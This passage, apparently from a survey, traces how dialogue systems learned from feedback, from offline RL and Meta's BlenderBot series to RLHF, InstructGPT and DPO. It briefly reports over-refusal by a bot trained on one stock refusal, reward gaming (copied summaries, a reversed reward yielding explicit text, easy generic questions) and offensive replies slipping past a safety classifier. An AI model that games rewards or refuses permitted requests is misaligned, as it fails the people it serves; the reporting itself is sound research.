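| KL penalty with soft maximum, after Jaques and colleagues | – | −10.05 |
| Imitate the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 |
| Estimate the values of recorded play, then choose well | −5.14 | −5.91 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 |

With the original reward, the recorded dialogues were already nearly optimal, and reinforcement learning brought no improvement. It helped only when the goal differed from what the people in those dialogues had been doing.

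The fourth method in the table, which is simpler than ILQL, estimates how well the recorded play turned out after each word and favours words that turned out well. Unlike ILQL, it doesn't assume that later choices will improve too. It achieved about 94% of ILQL's gain over plain imitation. ILQL's assumption matters most when the way to a good result passes through a state from which most recorded players did badly. Snell and colleagues built such a case from the word game Wordle, in which ILQL gave the correct path the higher value and the simpler method favoured the wrong one.

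ILQL also learned from noisy human judgements. After training on four million Reddit comments, it produced no comments that a filter classed as toxic, while a model trained only on non-toxic comments sometimes did. A program did the scoring, as with the picture game. Training ILQL took about twice as long as ordinary imitation learning.

### Multi-turn methods since 2023

Value-based offline learning now helps in conversations with a measurable outcome, such as making a sale or identifying a picture, though most of the evidence comes from simulated partners. Its benefit for open-ended chat is still unproven. In the clearest test, by Jaques and colleagues, people preferred the bots without this training.

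*On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) compares three offline methods that use the quality of a complete reply as the reward, and reports that they clearly improve on imitation without making training unstable. Some later methods keep the learned values but make them easier to train. *Q-SFT* (2024) turns Q-learning into weighted supervised training. Its final policy multiplies the original probability by an exponential of the learned value. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents with the asymmetric error from ILQL, but estimates one value per complete message instead of one per word.

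Other methods do not use learned values. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) trains the model to imitate recorded conversations, weighting each by its reward, and reports large gains in question answering where the bot may first ask for clarification. The researchers generated the conversations with language models, run at different levels of randomness to get enough variety.

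A method from Alibaba went from stored human conversations to a live service. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, used 2,000 dialogues between pharmacists and patients to teach a model what to ask and when to stop. They avoided Q values because offline estimates of them are unstable. Instead, a language model read the rest of each recorded dialogue and listed the facts that the pharmacist went on to find out. The new model's question then earned

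R = R_stop · (1 + β · R_question)

plus a small adjustment for format and length. R_stop is 1 if the model correctly decides whether to continue, and 0 otherwise. R_question is 1 for a question aimed at one of the listed facts, 0.5 for a relevant but imprecise question and 0 for an irrelevant one. A good question therefore earns nothing if the conversation should already have ended.

The researchers had to keep generic facts off the list. Pharmacists often ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine, so a model could have earned easy rewards by asking every patient about it. After training, a model with seven billion parameters asked precisely targeted questions more than three times as often as before, and it ended conversations at the right point over 92% of the time. In Alibaba's own evaluation of the live service, a model trained this way successfully completed more tasks than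 human experts. The method depends on good experts because it rewards a model for pursuing the facts that the pharmacist pursued. It would not reward a better line of questioning that no pharmacist had thought of.

Collecting new data between rounds of training avoids some of the limits of a fixed dataset. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared offline, partly online and fully online training on mathematics and instruction following. Offline training did much worse than training on the model's own fresh answers. Partly online training did about as well as fully online training, so the data did not have to be perfectly up to date.

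Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, apply a similar compromise to conversations. A company deploys a bot for some days or weeks, records what happens, retrains the bot on the record and deploys it again. For every reply in the record, the researchers add up the discounted rewards that followed:

G = r₁ + γ · r₂ + γ² · r₃ + …

A reward model learns to predict the return G from the conversation and the reply. Its prediction is the reply's Q value if the current bot continues the conversation as usual. The bot then generates several replies to the same message, and training makes those with higher predicted values more likely.

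This procedure never takes a maximum over future replies, so the overestimation described above cannot build up from step to step. The bot still improves over the whole conversation if the predictions are right. Suppose the new policy chooses only the first reply and the old policy chooses the rest. The expected outcome is at least as good as before, because the new policy favours replies with higher values. The same is true if the new policy also chooses the second reply, then the third, and so on to the end.

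Jiang and colleagues tested the method in six kinds of negotiation between language models, where it outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn alternatives over several rounds. They considered estimating the values of the best possible policy, as Q-learning does, but rejected this because repeated improvement without new data would soon lead the bot to replies unlike any in the recorded data.

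Fresh data does not help if the bot is nearly deterministic, because the reward model then has only one kind of reply to learn from. Translation researchers had met the same problem in commercial logs. Jiang and colleagues suggest randomly varying the bot's tone, length and use of emojis during data collection. The values would then describe a more varied bot than the one being improved, so the developer would need to correct for the difference, for example with the importance weights used in counterfactual learning.

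## Chatbots that keep learning after release, 2019–2023

Researchers at Facebook, later Meta, built a series of chatbots around this cycle of release and retraining. The first was the "self-feeding" chatbot that Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) describe in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*. After its release, this bot had no star or thumbs-up/down ratings and could learn only from what people typed.

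### The self-feeding chatbot

The bot made small talk by choosing among about 128,000 replies that people had written. Hancock and colleagues first trained it on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers get to know each other. A second network learned from 1,000 rated examples to estimate how satisfied the other person was. The released bot then worked like this:

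1. After each message from the user, the second network gives a satisfaction score between 0 and 1.
2. If the score is above 0.5, the program stores the user's message as an example of a good reply, and the conversation continues.
3. If the score is lower, the bot apologises and asks what it should have said instead. The program stores the answer along with the conversation up to the bot's mistake, and the bot asks for a new topic.
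4. The researchers periodically retrain the bot on everything the program has stored.

The second step relies on both speakers in small talk making the same kinds of remarks. A bot can learn to chat by imitating what a person says about their dog, but it can't learn to answer questions by imitating the people who ask them.

Users were asked what the bot could have said instead of a bad reply. In a sample of 200 answers, 53% would have worked word for word as replies, and the others were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. For example, after one user asked the bot about its last mistake and it replied that it had a toothpick business, the user wrote "told me about a recent mistake." Hancock and colleagues did not edit the answers and trained the network to predict them from the conversation, as in forward prediction. But this network did not see the bot's bad reply, so it was learning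 to predict something close to a better one.

The table shows the percentage of times the retrained bot picked the real human reply from 20 candidates. Each column is for a different number of PersonaChat examples that the bot started with.

| Added to the PersonaChat examples | 20,000 examples | 131,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4 | 45.0 |
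| 60,000 answers to the bot's question | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| Both | 39.7 | 46.3 |
| 32,000 of the bot's own replies, chosen for high satisfaction | 22.7 | 40.4 |
| 33,000 of the bot's own replies, unfiltered | 19.3 | 39.0 |

When the bot had few PersonaChat examples to train on, the 120,000 new ones helped about as much as 40,000 more from PersonaChat, which would have given a score of 39.1%. With the full PersonaChat collection, the new examples added only 1.6 points. Answers to the bot's question were about three times as useful as messages from satisfied users, probably because each answer addressed a mistake the bot had made. Answers collected after a round of retraining were slightly more useful than older ones. These scores measure how well the bot ranks replies and don't show whether people enjoyed talking to it more.

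Training the bot on its own replies made it much worse because it learned to repeat its mistakes, and filtering the replies helped little. Hancock and colleagues trained a network on over 34,000 ratings to find the bot's best replies, but at most 70% of those it picked were good, even when it had to find only a tenth of the good ones. A good reply looks like ordinary conversation, so recognising one is as hard as choosing one. Complaints are much easier to recognise because they resemble each other.

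Users' reactions were a better guide to when the bot should ask for help than its own confidence. A network that estimated users' satisfaction from their reactions caught 84% of the bot's mistakes, and 84% of the replies it flagged were mistakes. A rule based on the bot's uncertainty caught only 4% of mistakes when set so that half the replies it flagged were mistakes. In small talk, a bot may be uncertain simply because several replies would be good.

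### Comparing kinds of feedback

Whereas the self-feeding chatbot collected only one kind of criticism, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds on the same conversations. The study used two bots of about three billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, which search the internet before replying. Crowdworkers asked the bots for help with tasks such as finding a small hypoallergenic dog or a child-friendly resort in Nassau.

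The crowdworker marked each reply as good or bad. If a reply was bad, they explained in their own words what was wrong and chose the type of failure: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. They then supplied a better query, pointed out the relevant search result, or wrote a better reply. The bot used this correction in its next turn, so that a weak bot did not get stuck.

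The researchers trained new versions of the bots on each kind of feedback, and other crowdworkers talked to them. The table gives the percentage of replies that these crowdworkers considered good.

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Good/bad labels, to choose among finished replies | 36.1 | 53.7 |
| Good/bad labels, to select replies for training | 36.4 | – |
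| Free text | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Good/bad labels, with Director | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Better replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Good/bad labels and corrections to steps, with Director | 47.0 | 59.1 |

Correcting the failed step helped both bots more than any other single kind of feedback. It beat supplying a better reply by 4.5 points for SeeKeR and 1.7 points for BlenderBot 2. SeeKeR writes out the information it has selected before composing a reply, so a correction can train that step directly. Better replies were more useful than good/bad labels for BlenderBot 2, but less useful for SeeKeR.

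People also scored each whole conversation out of 5. Using Director with good/bad labels alone slightly lowered the score, from 3.09 to 3.07 for BlenderBot 2 and from 3.52 to 3.48 for SeeKeR. Adding corrections raised the scores to 3.38 and 3.73.

Xu and colleagues then collected a second round of feedback on the improved bots and trained SeeKeR with Director again. The word overlap between its replies and human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar tasks and from 20.9 to 21.5 on new ones. The second round had nearly twice as much training data as the first, so it is unclear how much of this small gain came from newer feedback. They did not have people rate the retrained bot.

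### Director: a judgement on every word

Director makes use of bad examples, which ordinary training on text has to discard. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model a second output layer. The usual layer gives the probability P_LM that each word in the vocabulary comes next. The new one gives the probability P_good that the text would still be acceptable with that word added. The bot combines the two:

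P(w) = P_LM(w) · P_good(w)^γ / Z

Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and γ sets the influence of the second layer. Suppose the bot has written "You are an", and the language model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.6 and "expert" 0.4. If P_good is 0.1 for "idiot" and 0.9 for "expert", the products at γ = 1 are 0.06 and 0.36. Dividing each by their sum gives "idiot" a probability of 0.14 and "expert" 0.86. The formula resembles the best policy under a KL penalty, with log P_good as the reward and γ in place of 1/c, but it works on one word at a time.

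In training, every word of a disliked reply counts as a bad example. This should do limited damage, because harmless words also appear in many good replies. The two layers share the rest of the network, and training alternates between ordinary text and labelled replies.

Reranking, the older approach, generates several complete replies and picks the one that a separate model scores highest. It can't help if all the replies are bad, whereas Director guides the choice of each word and can correct a reply partway through a sentence. Arora and colleagues tested both methods on abusive messages, using an independent classifier to judge whether the replies were safe. The original model replied safely 61% of the time, compared with 75% with reranking and 90% with Director, with little change in the quality of ordinary conversation. Director took 0.32 seconds per reply, compared with 0.23 seconds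 for the original model and 2 to 4 seconds for two earlier methods that also guide each word.

### Turning criticism into better replies

The best results in the 2022 comparison needed feedback on every reply, which few real users would give. Written complaints come more naturally to users. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, therefore kept all the written criticism in the same data, but kept the labels and corrections for only a fifth of the replies. Their method, Juicer, fills in the missing labels and corrections.

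Juicer starts by training two models on the labelled fifth of the replies. The first predicts whether a reply was good, and the second, the corrector, rewrites a bad reply using the user's complaint. If the bot abruptly changes the subject and the user asks to go back to fruit drinks, the corrector might produce a remark about watermelons. The first model then labels all the remaining replies, and the corrector writes 60 alternatives to each bad one. Juicer keeps the alternative that the first model rates highest, or none if it rates them all as bad. Finally, the researchers retrain the chatbot on the good and corrected replies.

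A complaint such as "You are talking nonsense!" contains little that the corrector can use. Juicer therefore keeps only cases where the bot's next message in the recorded conversation resembled the complaint, which suggests that the bot could act on the feedback. About 62% of cases passed this test.

BlenderBot 2's share of good replies rose from 33.2% to 39.4% with the labelled corrections alone. Juicer raised it to 41.9%. Juicer with Director raised it to 45.5%, close to the 47.0% that Director had reached with all the labels and corrections.

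Juicer depends on users explaining what went wrong. In this data, an explanation followed every bad reply, and including it in the input raised the first model's accuracy from about 75% to 95%. On conversations with the public, its accuracy rose only from 57% to 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The model had not been trained on such conversations, but Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that real users may not explain their complaints.

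### BlenderBot 3 in public

Those public conversations came from BlenderBot 3, which Meta released on a website for adults in the United States in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and remember earlier conversations. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down they chose a reason, and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta planned to retrain the bot in large batches, which left time to filter out the kind of abuse that had ended Tay's release.

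*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the data that Meta made public, which contain 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. Its detailed analysis covers the first three and a half months. Users rated about 4.5% of the bot's messages, with likes and dislikes almost evenly split. People in LambdaMOO had rewarded or punished Cobot at close to the same rate in 2000.

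Xu and colleagues estimated how much of this feedback was usable by having three crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and taking the majority view.

| User's reaction | Messages that crowdworkers considered good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 38.4% |

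A thumbs-up added little information, since most unrated messages were good too. A thumbs-down was more informative, but crowdworkers approved of about half the disliked messages when users' reasons for disliking them are weighted by how often they were given. The 2022 report found much higher agreement on dislikes, 79%, because it counted a message as bad if any of the three crowdworkers disliked it.

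Shuster and colleagues show the bot giving vague answers to specific questions, getting facts wrong and talking as if it were sentient. It also said offensive things despite a safety classifier, a list of forbidden words and prepared replies on sensitive subjects. Users marked about 0.1% of messages, more than 2,000 in total, as inappropriate. Crowdworkers judged 1.1% of a sample inappropriate, so users probably left most such messages unreported.

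The safety classifier scored 80 to 94 out of 100 for detecting unsafe messages on older tests, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a bot, but 51 on data from the release. The score was lower partly because any unsafe message the bot sent had already got past the classifier. After being retrained on labelled messages from the release, the classifier scored 98. The crowdworkers had evidently not tried everything the public would.

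### Finding the trolls

About 30% of users had hostile conversations with BlenderBot 3 or sent it toxic messages. Crowdworkers rated 45.5% of the human messages in these adversarial conversations as good, compared with 75.4% in the others. A conversation counted as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for ways to learn from users when some of them deliberately give bad feedback. They simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. "Helpers" labelled them correctly, and "trolls" gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

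To find false labels without knowing the right ones, the researchers divided the data into parts. They trained a classifier on all but one part and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out, then repeated this for every part. A single disagreement may mean that the classifier is wrong, but a user who disagrees with it again and again is probably a troll. One version of the method gives each label the score

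score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

where f is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, and g is the average of f over the same user's other labels. Suppose f is 0.4 and α is 0.5. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.65, but if they average 0.2, it is 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would keep the doubtful label from the reliable user and remove it from the other.

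The table gives the final classifier's error rate in per cent. In the last column, half the users are "gaslight" trolls, who write only hard-to-detect unsafe messages and label them all safe.

| Method | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the data | 4 | 31 | 21 |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5 | 19 | 31 |
| Remove suspicious users | 6 | 23 | 38 |
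| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Combined score, as above | 4 | 15 | 30 |
| Remove exactly the trolls' data | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Removing whole users discards the correct labels that trolls sometimes give. Combining both kinds of evidence cut the error from 31% to 12%. Against gaslight trolls, every method in the table that had to find the trolls itself did worse than no filtering. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of messages like theirs, so the classifier could not recognise them. When the researchers removed suspicious labels one by one, they caught only 12% of the false ones, and most of the labels they removed were correct.

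The simulation used only 200 training messages. Ju and colleagues also tested the combined score on 527 messages that real people had sent to BlenderBot 3, and it identified poor messages better than judging each message alone did.

Filtering out unreliable users had a smaller effect on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, raising a reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0% in the 2023 study. One reason may be that people who abused the bot often still rated it honestly. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked in adversarial conversations, compared with 92% in other conversations, and dislikes were about equally reliable in both. Much of the noise in the ratings therefore probably came from ordinary disagreement, which a troll filter cannot remove.

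### Learning from the next message

Users had left more than 95% of the bot's messages unrated but had replied to most of them. Pang and colleagues looked for implicit feedback in these replies, using 3.1 million of the bot's messages. For each possible signal, such as a long or cheerful reply, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation whether a message would get that kind of reply. A smaller BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies, and the program chose the one with the highest predicted score.

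Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the bot's usual ones. The researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to check whether each reply was controversial or unfriendly. Its labels matched theirs on more than 90% of a test sample.

| Signal in the user's next message | New reply preferred | Usual reply preferred | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual replies) | – | – | 17.0 | 9.0 |
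| Any reply at all | 32.0 | 33.0 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| At least 20 words | 43.0 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| At least 5 words | 36.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| At least 5 words, not negative | 37.5 | 29.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, positive | 38.0 | 31.5 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | 36.5 | 27.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Choosing replies likely to get a long or joyful response gave a significant improvement. Choosing replies likely to get any response at all did not, and it produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because people tend to answer when provoked. Aiming for long responses made the bot unfriendly more often, while aiming for joyful ones halved the share of controversial replies. Pang and colleagues point out that aiming for joy could also mean avoiding serious subjects.

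Each percentage for controversial or unfriendly replies is based on 200 messages. The fall in controversial replies from 17% to 8.5% is unlikely to be chance, but the rise to 24.5% is borderline significant, and the rise in unfriendly replies could easily be chance. Some of the improvement in quality may have come from choosing among 20 candidates. The joyful signal's advantage was no longer significant when the researchers compared it with picking the most probable candidate.

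They also tried to predict how much longer the conversation would be, but dropped this signal because the classifiers were right less than 60% of the time. The user's next message was informative, but the data gave little evidence about a reply's later effects.

### Unpaid thumbs and paid labels

BlenderBot 3x, Meta's last bot in the series, was trained on the public's conversations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, together with crowdworkers' judgements. Xu and colleagues first tried different training data on a three-billion-parameter model. For bad replies they used the "Cringe loss", which lowers the probability of each word in the reply relative to another word that the model considers probable. The scores below are the percentage of new replies that their main reward model classed as good.

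| Training data added | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3 |
| Everything that users wrote | 79.0 |
| Everything that the bot wrote | 84.2 |
| Messages that users had rated | 85.1 |
| All the bot's messages, labelled by a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5 |
| All the bot's messages, labelled by the main reward model | 90.4 |
| The same, with a second round on the new bot's replies | 94.5 |

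Imitating users had helped the self-feeding chatbot, but now it made the chatbot worse. The earlier users were paid crowdworkers told to chat naturally, whereas many of the new ones were abusive. Training directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped only slightly. Most of the available gain came from using the ratings to train a reward model, which could then label every message. Kreutzer and colleagues had recommended this two-step approach in their 2020 survey. The scores overstate how well the last two methods worked, because the same reward model labelled the training data and graded the results.

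Training with the main reward model raised the bot's scores but made it less safe in the most hostile conversations, where the share of safe replies fell from 64% to 60%. Teaching the bot a single polite refusal raised that share to 99%, but the bot then refused so often that its quality score fell to 40%. The researchers then varied the refusals and added examples of harmless conversations in which refusing was wrong. This kept the bot safe in nearly all hostile conversations and restored its quality score to 90%.

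People then compared the full-sized bots and judged 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, against 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's. A chatbot could therefore improve substantially by learning from conversations after its release, but this result depended on paid work. A reward model trained on about 23,000 judgements from crowdworkers was 88.8% accurate, while one trained on most of the 94,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users was 80.7% accurate. Adding the filtered user ratings to the crowdworkers' judgements raised accuracy only to 89.2%. Crowdworkers also supplied the correct answers for this test, which favoured models trained on their judgements, but developers who wanted clean labels still had good reason to pay for them.

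The public mainly contributed conversations, which included subjects and provocations that researchers had not anticipated. Xu and colleagues note that OpenAI had already divided the work similarly for its 2022 model InstructGPT, by having paid labellers judge responses to real users' requests.

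## From dialogue feedback to the preference training of language models

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The basic design of RLHF came from experiments with simulated robots and video games, and one essential equation came from early chat research. Other parts of RLHF resemble older dialogue systems, but there is little sign that its developers drew on them.

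### Comparing video clips

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't easily demonstrate it or describe it in a formula. A person watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to predict these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent trained on the predicted rewards. As it trained, people compared new clips of its latest behaviour.

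After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. On eight standard robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results were poor when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same volley went on endlessly.

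Christiano and colleagues say they followed earlier work on small control problems. Their long list of studies on learning from ratings and rankings includes a 2012 paper on dialogue control by Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, but they do not say they drew on it. They do not cite PARADISE, NJFun or Cobot. PARADISE had similarly fitted a reward function to callers' judgements twenty years earlier, but there is no documented link between the two.

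### What came from dialogue research

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to GPT-2. Labellers read four continuations of a story, or four summaries of a text, and chose the best. The researchers added a KL penalty to stop the model from drifting into nonsense, which they credited to Jaques and colleagues' work on melodies and chat. Both use the same equation, so this is the clearest case of preference training taking a technique from dialogue research.

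Without the penalty, a model rewarded for cheerful text wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" But the penalty only keeps text natural and cannot make up for a wrong reward. When a coding error reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact, the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, because labellers had instructions to rate such text very low.

Ziegler and colleagues also cite the film experiment of Li and colleagues. Ziegler's team had collected labels continuously during training, which made the system hard to debug and careless labellers hard to catch. They therefore recommend collecting labels in batches, and note that Li and colleagues reached similar conclusions for dialogue. They list the translation studies with simulated and student raters, and the self-feeding chatbot, as related work.

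Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, again credit the KL penalty to the 2019 chat study. They cite ACUTE-Eval in support of using comparisons instead of ratings. Weston, who invented forward prediction, had helped develop this method for evaluating dialogue. They mention the eBay translation study, the map-question parser and the self-feeding chatbot only as examples of training on human feedback.

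Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), who introduced InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, cite the same three examples and the 2019 chat study. They say that such work influenced the use of RLHF for summaries, but do not specify how. Ryan Lowe is also a personal link, having co-written a 2016 paper that trained translation systems on BLEU before working on both the 2020 and 2022 studies. Influence also ran the other way, as the 2020 survey by Kreutzer and colleagues, which recommended training a reward model first, cites Christiano and colleagues.

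### The standard procedure

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in four steps:

1. Demonstrations: labellers write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. The result is the original policy p.
2. Comparisons: for 33,000 prompts, labellers rank between four and nine answers from the model. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs.
3. Reward model: a second language model, whose output is a single number, learns to predict which answer in each pair the labeller preferred.
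4. Reinforcement learning: the policy π answers 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores its answers, and training raises the total reward.

The total reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − c · log [π(y | x) / p(y | x)]

Here r̂ is the reward model's score, and c sets the strength of the KL penalty, as in the chat experiments. Current papers usually write c as β. The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is related to REINFORCE and limits how far each update can change the policy. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in ordinary text during this step, because the model otherwise got worse at some standard language tests.

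Developers can repeat steps 2 to 4 with answers from the improved model, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons used answers from models trained only on demonstrations.

| Part of RLHF | Earlier form | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations first | Flight and cinema booking (2008, 2018) | Resemblance only |
| Comparing answers | Students' comparisons of translations (2018) | Came from Christiano and colleagues; Stiennon and colleagues cite a dialogue study in support |
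| Reward model | PARADISE (1997), translation (2018) | Resemblance to PARADISE; Ziegler and colleagues cite the translation study as related work |
| Learning from the policy's own answers | Film questions and translation (2016–2017) | Common ancestor in REINFORCE |
| KL penalty | Melodies (2016), chat (2019) | Same equation, with its source cited |
| Collecting feedback in batches | Film questions (2016) | Cited as supporting evidence |

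One aim of dialogue research was to reward a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. InstructGPT's training cannot do this, because each episode ends after a single answer. A clarifying question is therefore rewarded only if the labeller happens to value it.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to the model trained only on demonstrations in 73%. They also preferred the smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

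### Why the gains were larger

Earlier attempts had achieved much less. The students' ratings raised translation quality by 1.1 BLEU points, and the chatbots of Jaques and colleagues ended up worse than the model they started from. OpenAI had paid and instructed its labellers, asked for comparisons, scored new answers with a reward model and started from a far stronger language model. No study has varied these four factors one at a time, but there is some evidence about the effect of each.

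Kreutzer and colleagues blamed unreliable ratings for the failure at eBay, which suggests that better labellers made the difference. The table shows how often people agreed in OpenAI's studies. Its last column corrects for chance using the formula for κ, assuming chance agreement of 25% with four options and 50% with two.

| Who was compared | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
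| Ziegler and colleagues: labellers, cheerful text | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: labellers, Reddit summaries | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: researchers, Reddit summaries | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: labellers with researchers | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues: researchers | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues: labellers who produced training data | 2 | 72.6% | 0.45 |
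| Ouyang and colleagues: other labellers | 2 | 77.3% | 0.55 |

The 38% and 46% come from an appendix. The main text of the same study gives them as agreement between researchers and labellers.

The 2019 labellers agreed about as well as the translation students, whose comparisons had an alpha of 0.24, although the students could also say they had no preference. Even without high agreement, 5,000 of the labellers' choices were enough to produce a large gain. People preferred the trained model's story continuations to the original model's in 86–88% of cases.

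Careful labelling affected what the models learned. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences, perhaps because copying is quick to check and rarely introduces errors. The resulting models copied 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in their summaries of news articles. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the researchers thought them fairly poor.

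Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a chat room for questions. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original Reddit posters in 61% of cases, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. Whether selecting labellers helps is less clear. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data had passed a screening test, but they agreed with each other slightly less than unscreened labellers did.

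Using comparisons explains less of the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but many scores could cluster around 7 and 8, and labellers shifted their standards as the model changed. Comparisons avoided these problems and made it easier to check labellers' work, but they were not always more informative. Christiano and colleagues found them much better than scores on robot tasks, where reward sizes varied widely, but neither was consistently better on video games. In translation and in later chatbot studies, ratings did at least as well as comparisons.

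A reward model trained on a small amount of human feedback can score a much larger number of new answers. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million of its own answers, with at most 60,000 human labels. Jaques and colleagues had objected in 2019 that asking people to press buttons does not scale, and a reward model largely removes that objection. But the 2018 translation study had already used a reward model, and its gain was still small.

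The stronger starting model is the most likely main cause. Under a KL penalty, the best policy only reweights answers that the original model might already give, so accurate feedback helps little if that model almost never writes a good one. A language model that already writes well can improve a great deal just by giving its better answers more often. Ziegler and colleagues found that 20,000 comparisons worked no better than 5,000 for changing the style of a story, and noted that pretrained models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

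The reward model also benefits from pretraining, because it usually starts from the same pretrained network. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. But size alone did not replace feedback, since labelers preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the much larger GPT-3.

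Some of the difference may also come from how researchers measured success. The translation studies used BLEU, whereas OpenAI asked people to judge the outputs. Ziegler and colleagues reported both human judgements and ROUGE, a measure of word overlap for summaries. Their models trained only on feedback had lower ROUGE scores than models that imitated human summaries, but labellers preferred them in 97% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 80% on news. With ROUGE alone, the feedback-trained models would have looked worse, and BLEU may similarly have hidden some of the benefit in translation. The choice of measure can't explain the poor results in chat, because people rated those bots directly.

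Human judgements can also overstate success, especially when the people who trained a model also grade it, as with the preference for copied summaries. In the 2020 study, about a third of the larger feedback-trained model's advantage over its supervised counterpart came from its longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test whether having labellers spend the same time writing demonstrations would have helped as much.

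### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They start from the KL-penalised objective, for which they cite the melody study and the 2020 chat study by Jaques and colleagues. Its best policy is

π\*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/c) / Z(x)

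Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = c · log [π\*(y | x) / p(y | x)] + c · log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, so nobody can calculate it. But the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. If people preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss for the new policy π is therefore

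L = −log σ( c · log [π(y₁ | x) / p(y₁ | x)] − c · log [π(y₂ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

This method is called DPO. The policy serves as its own reward model, since an answer's implied reward depends on how much more probable the answer is under the policy than under p.

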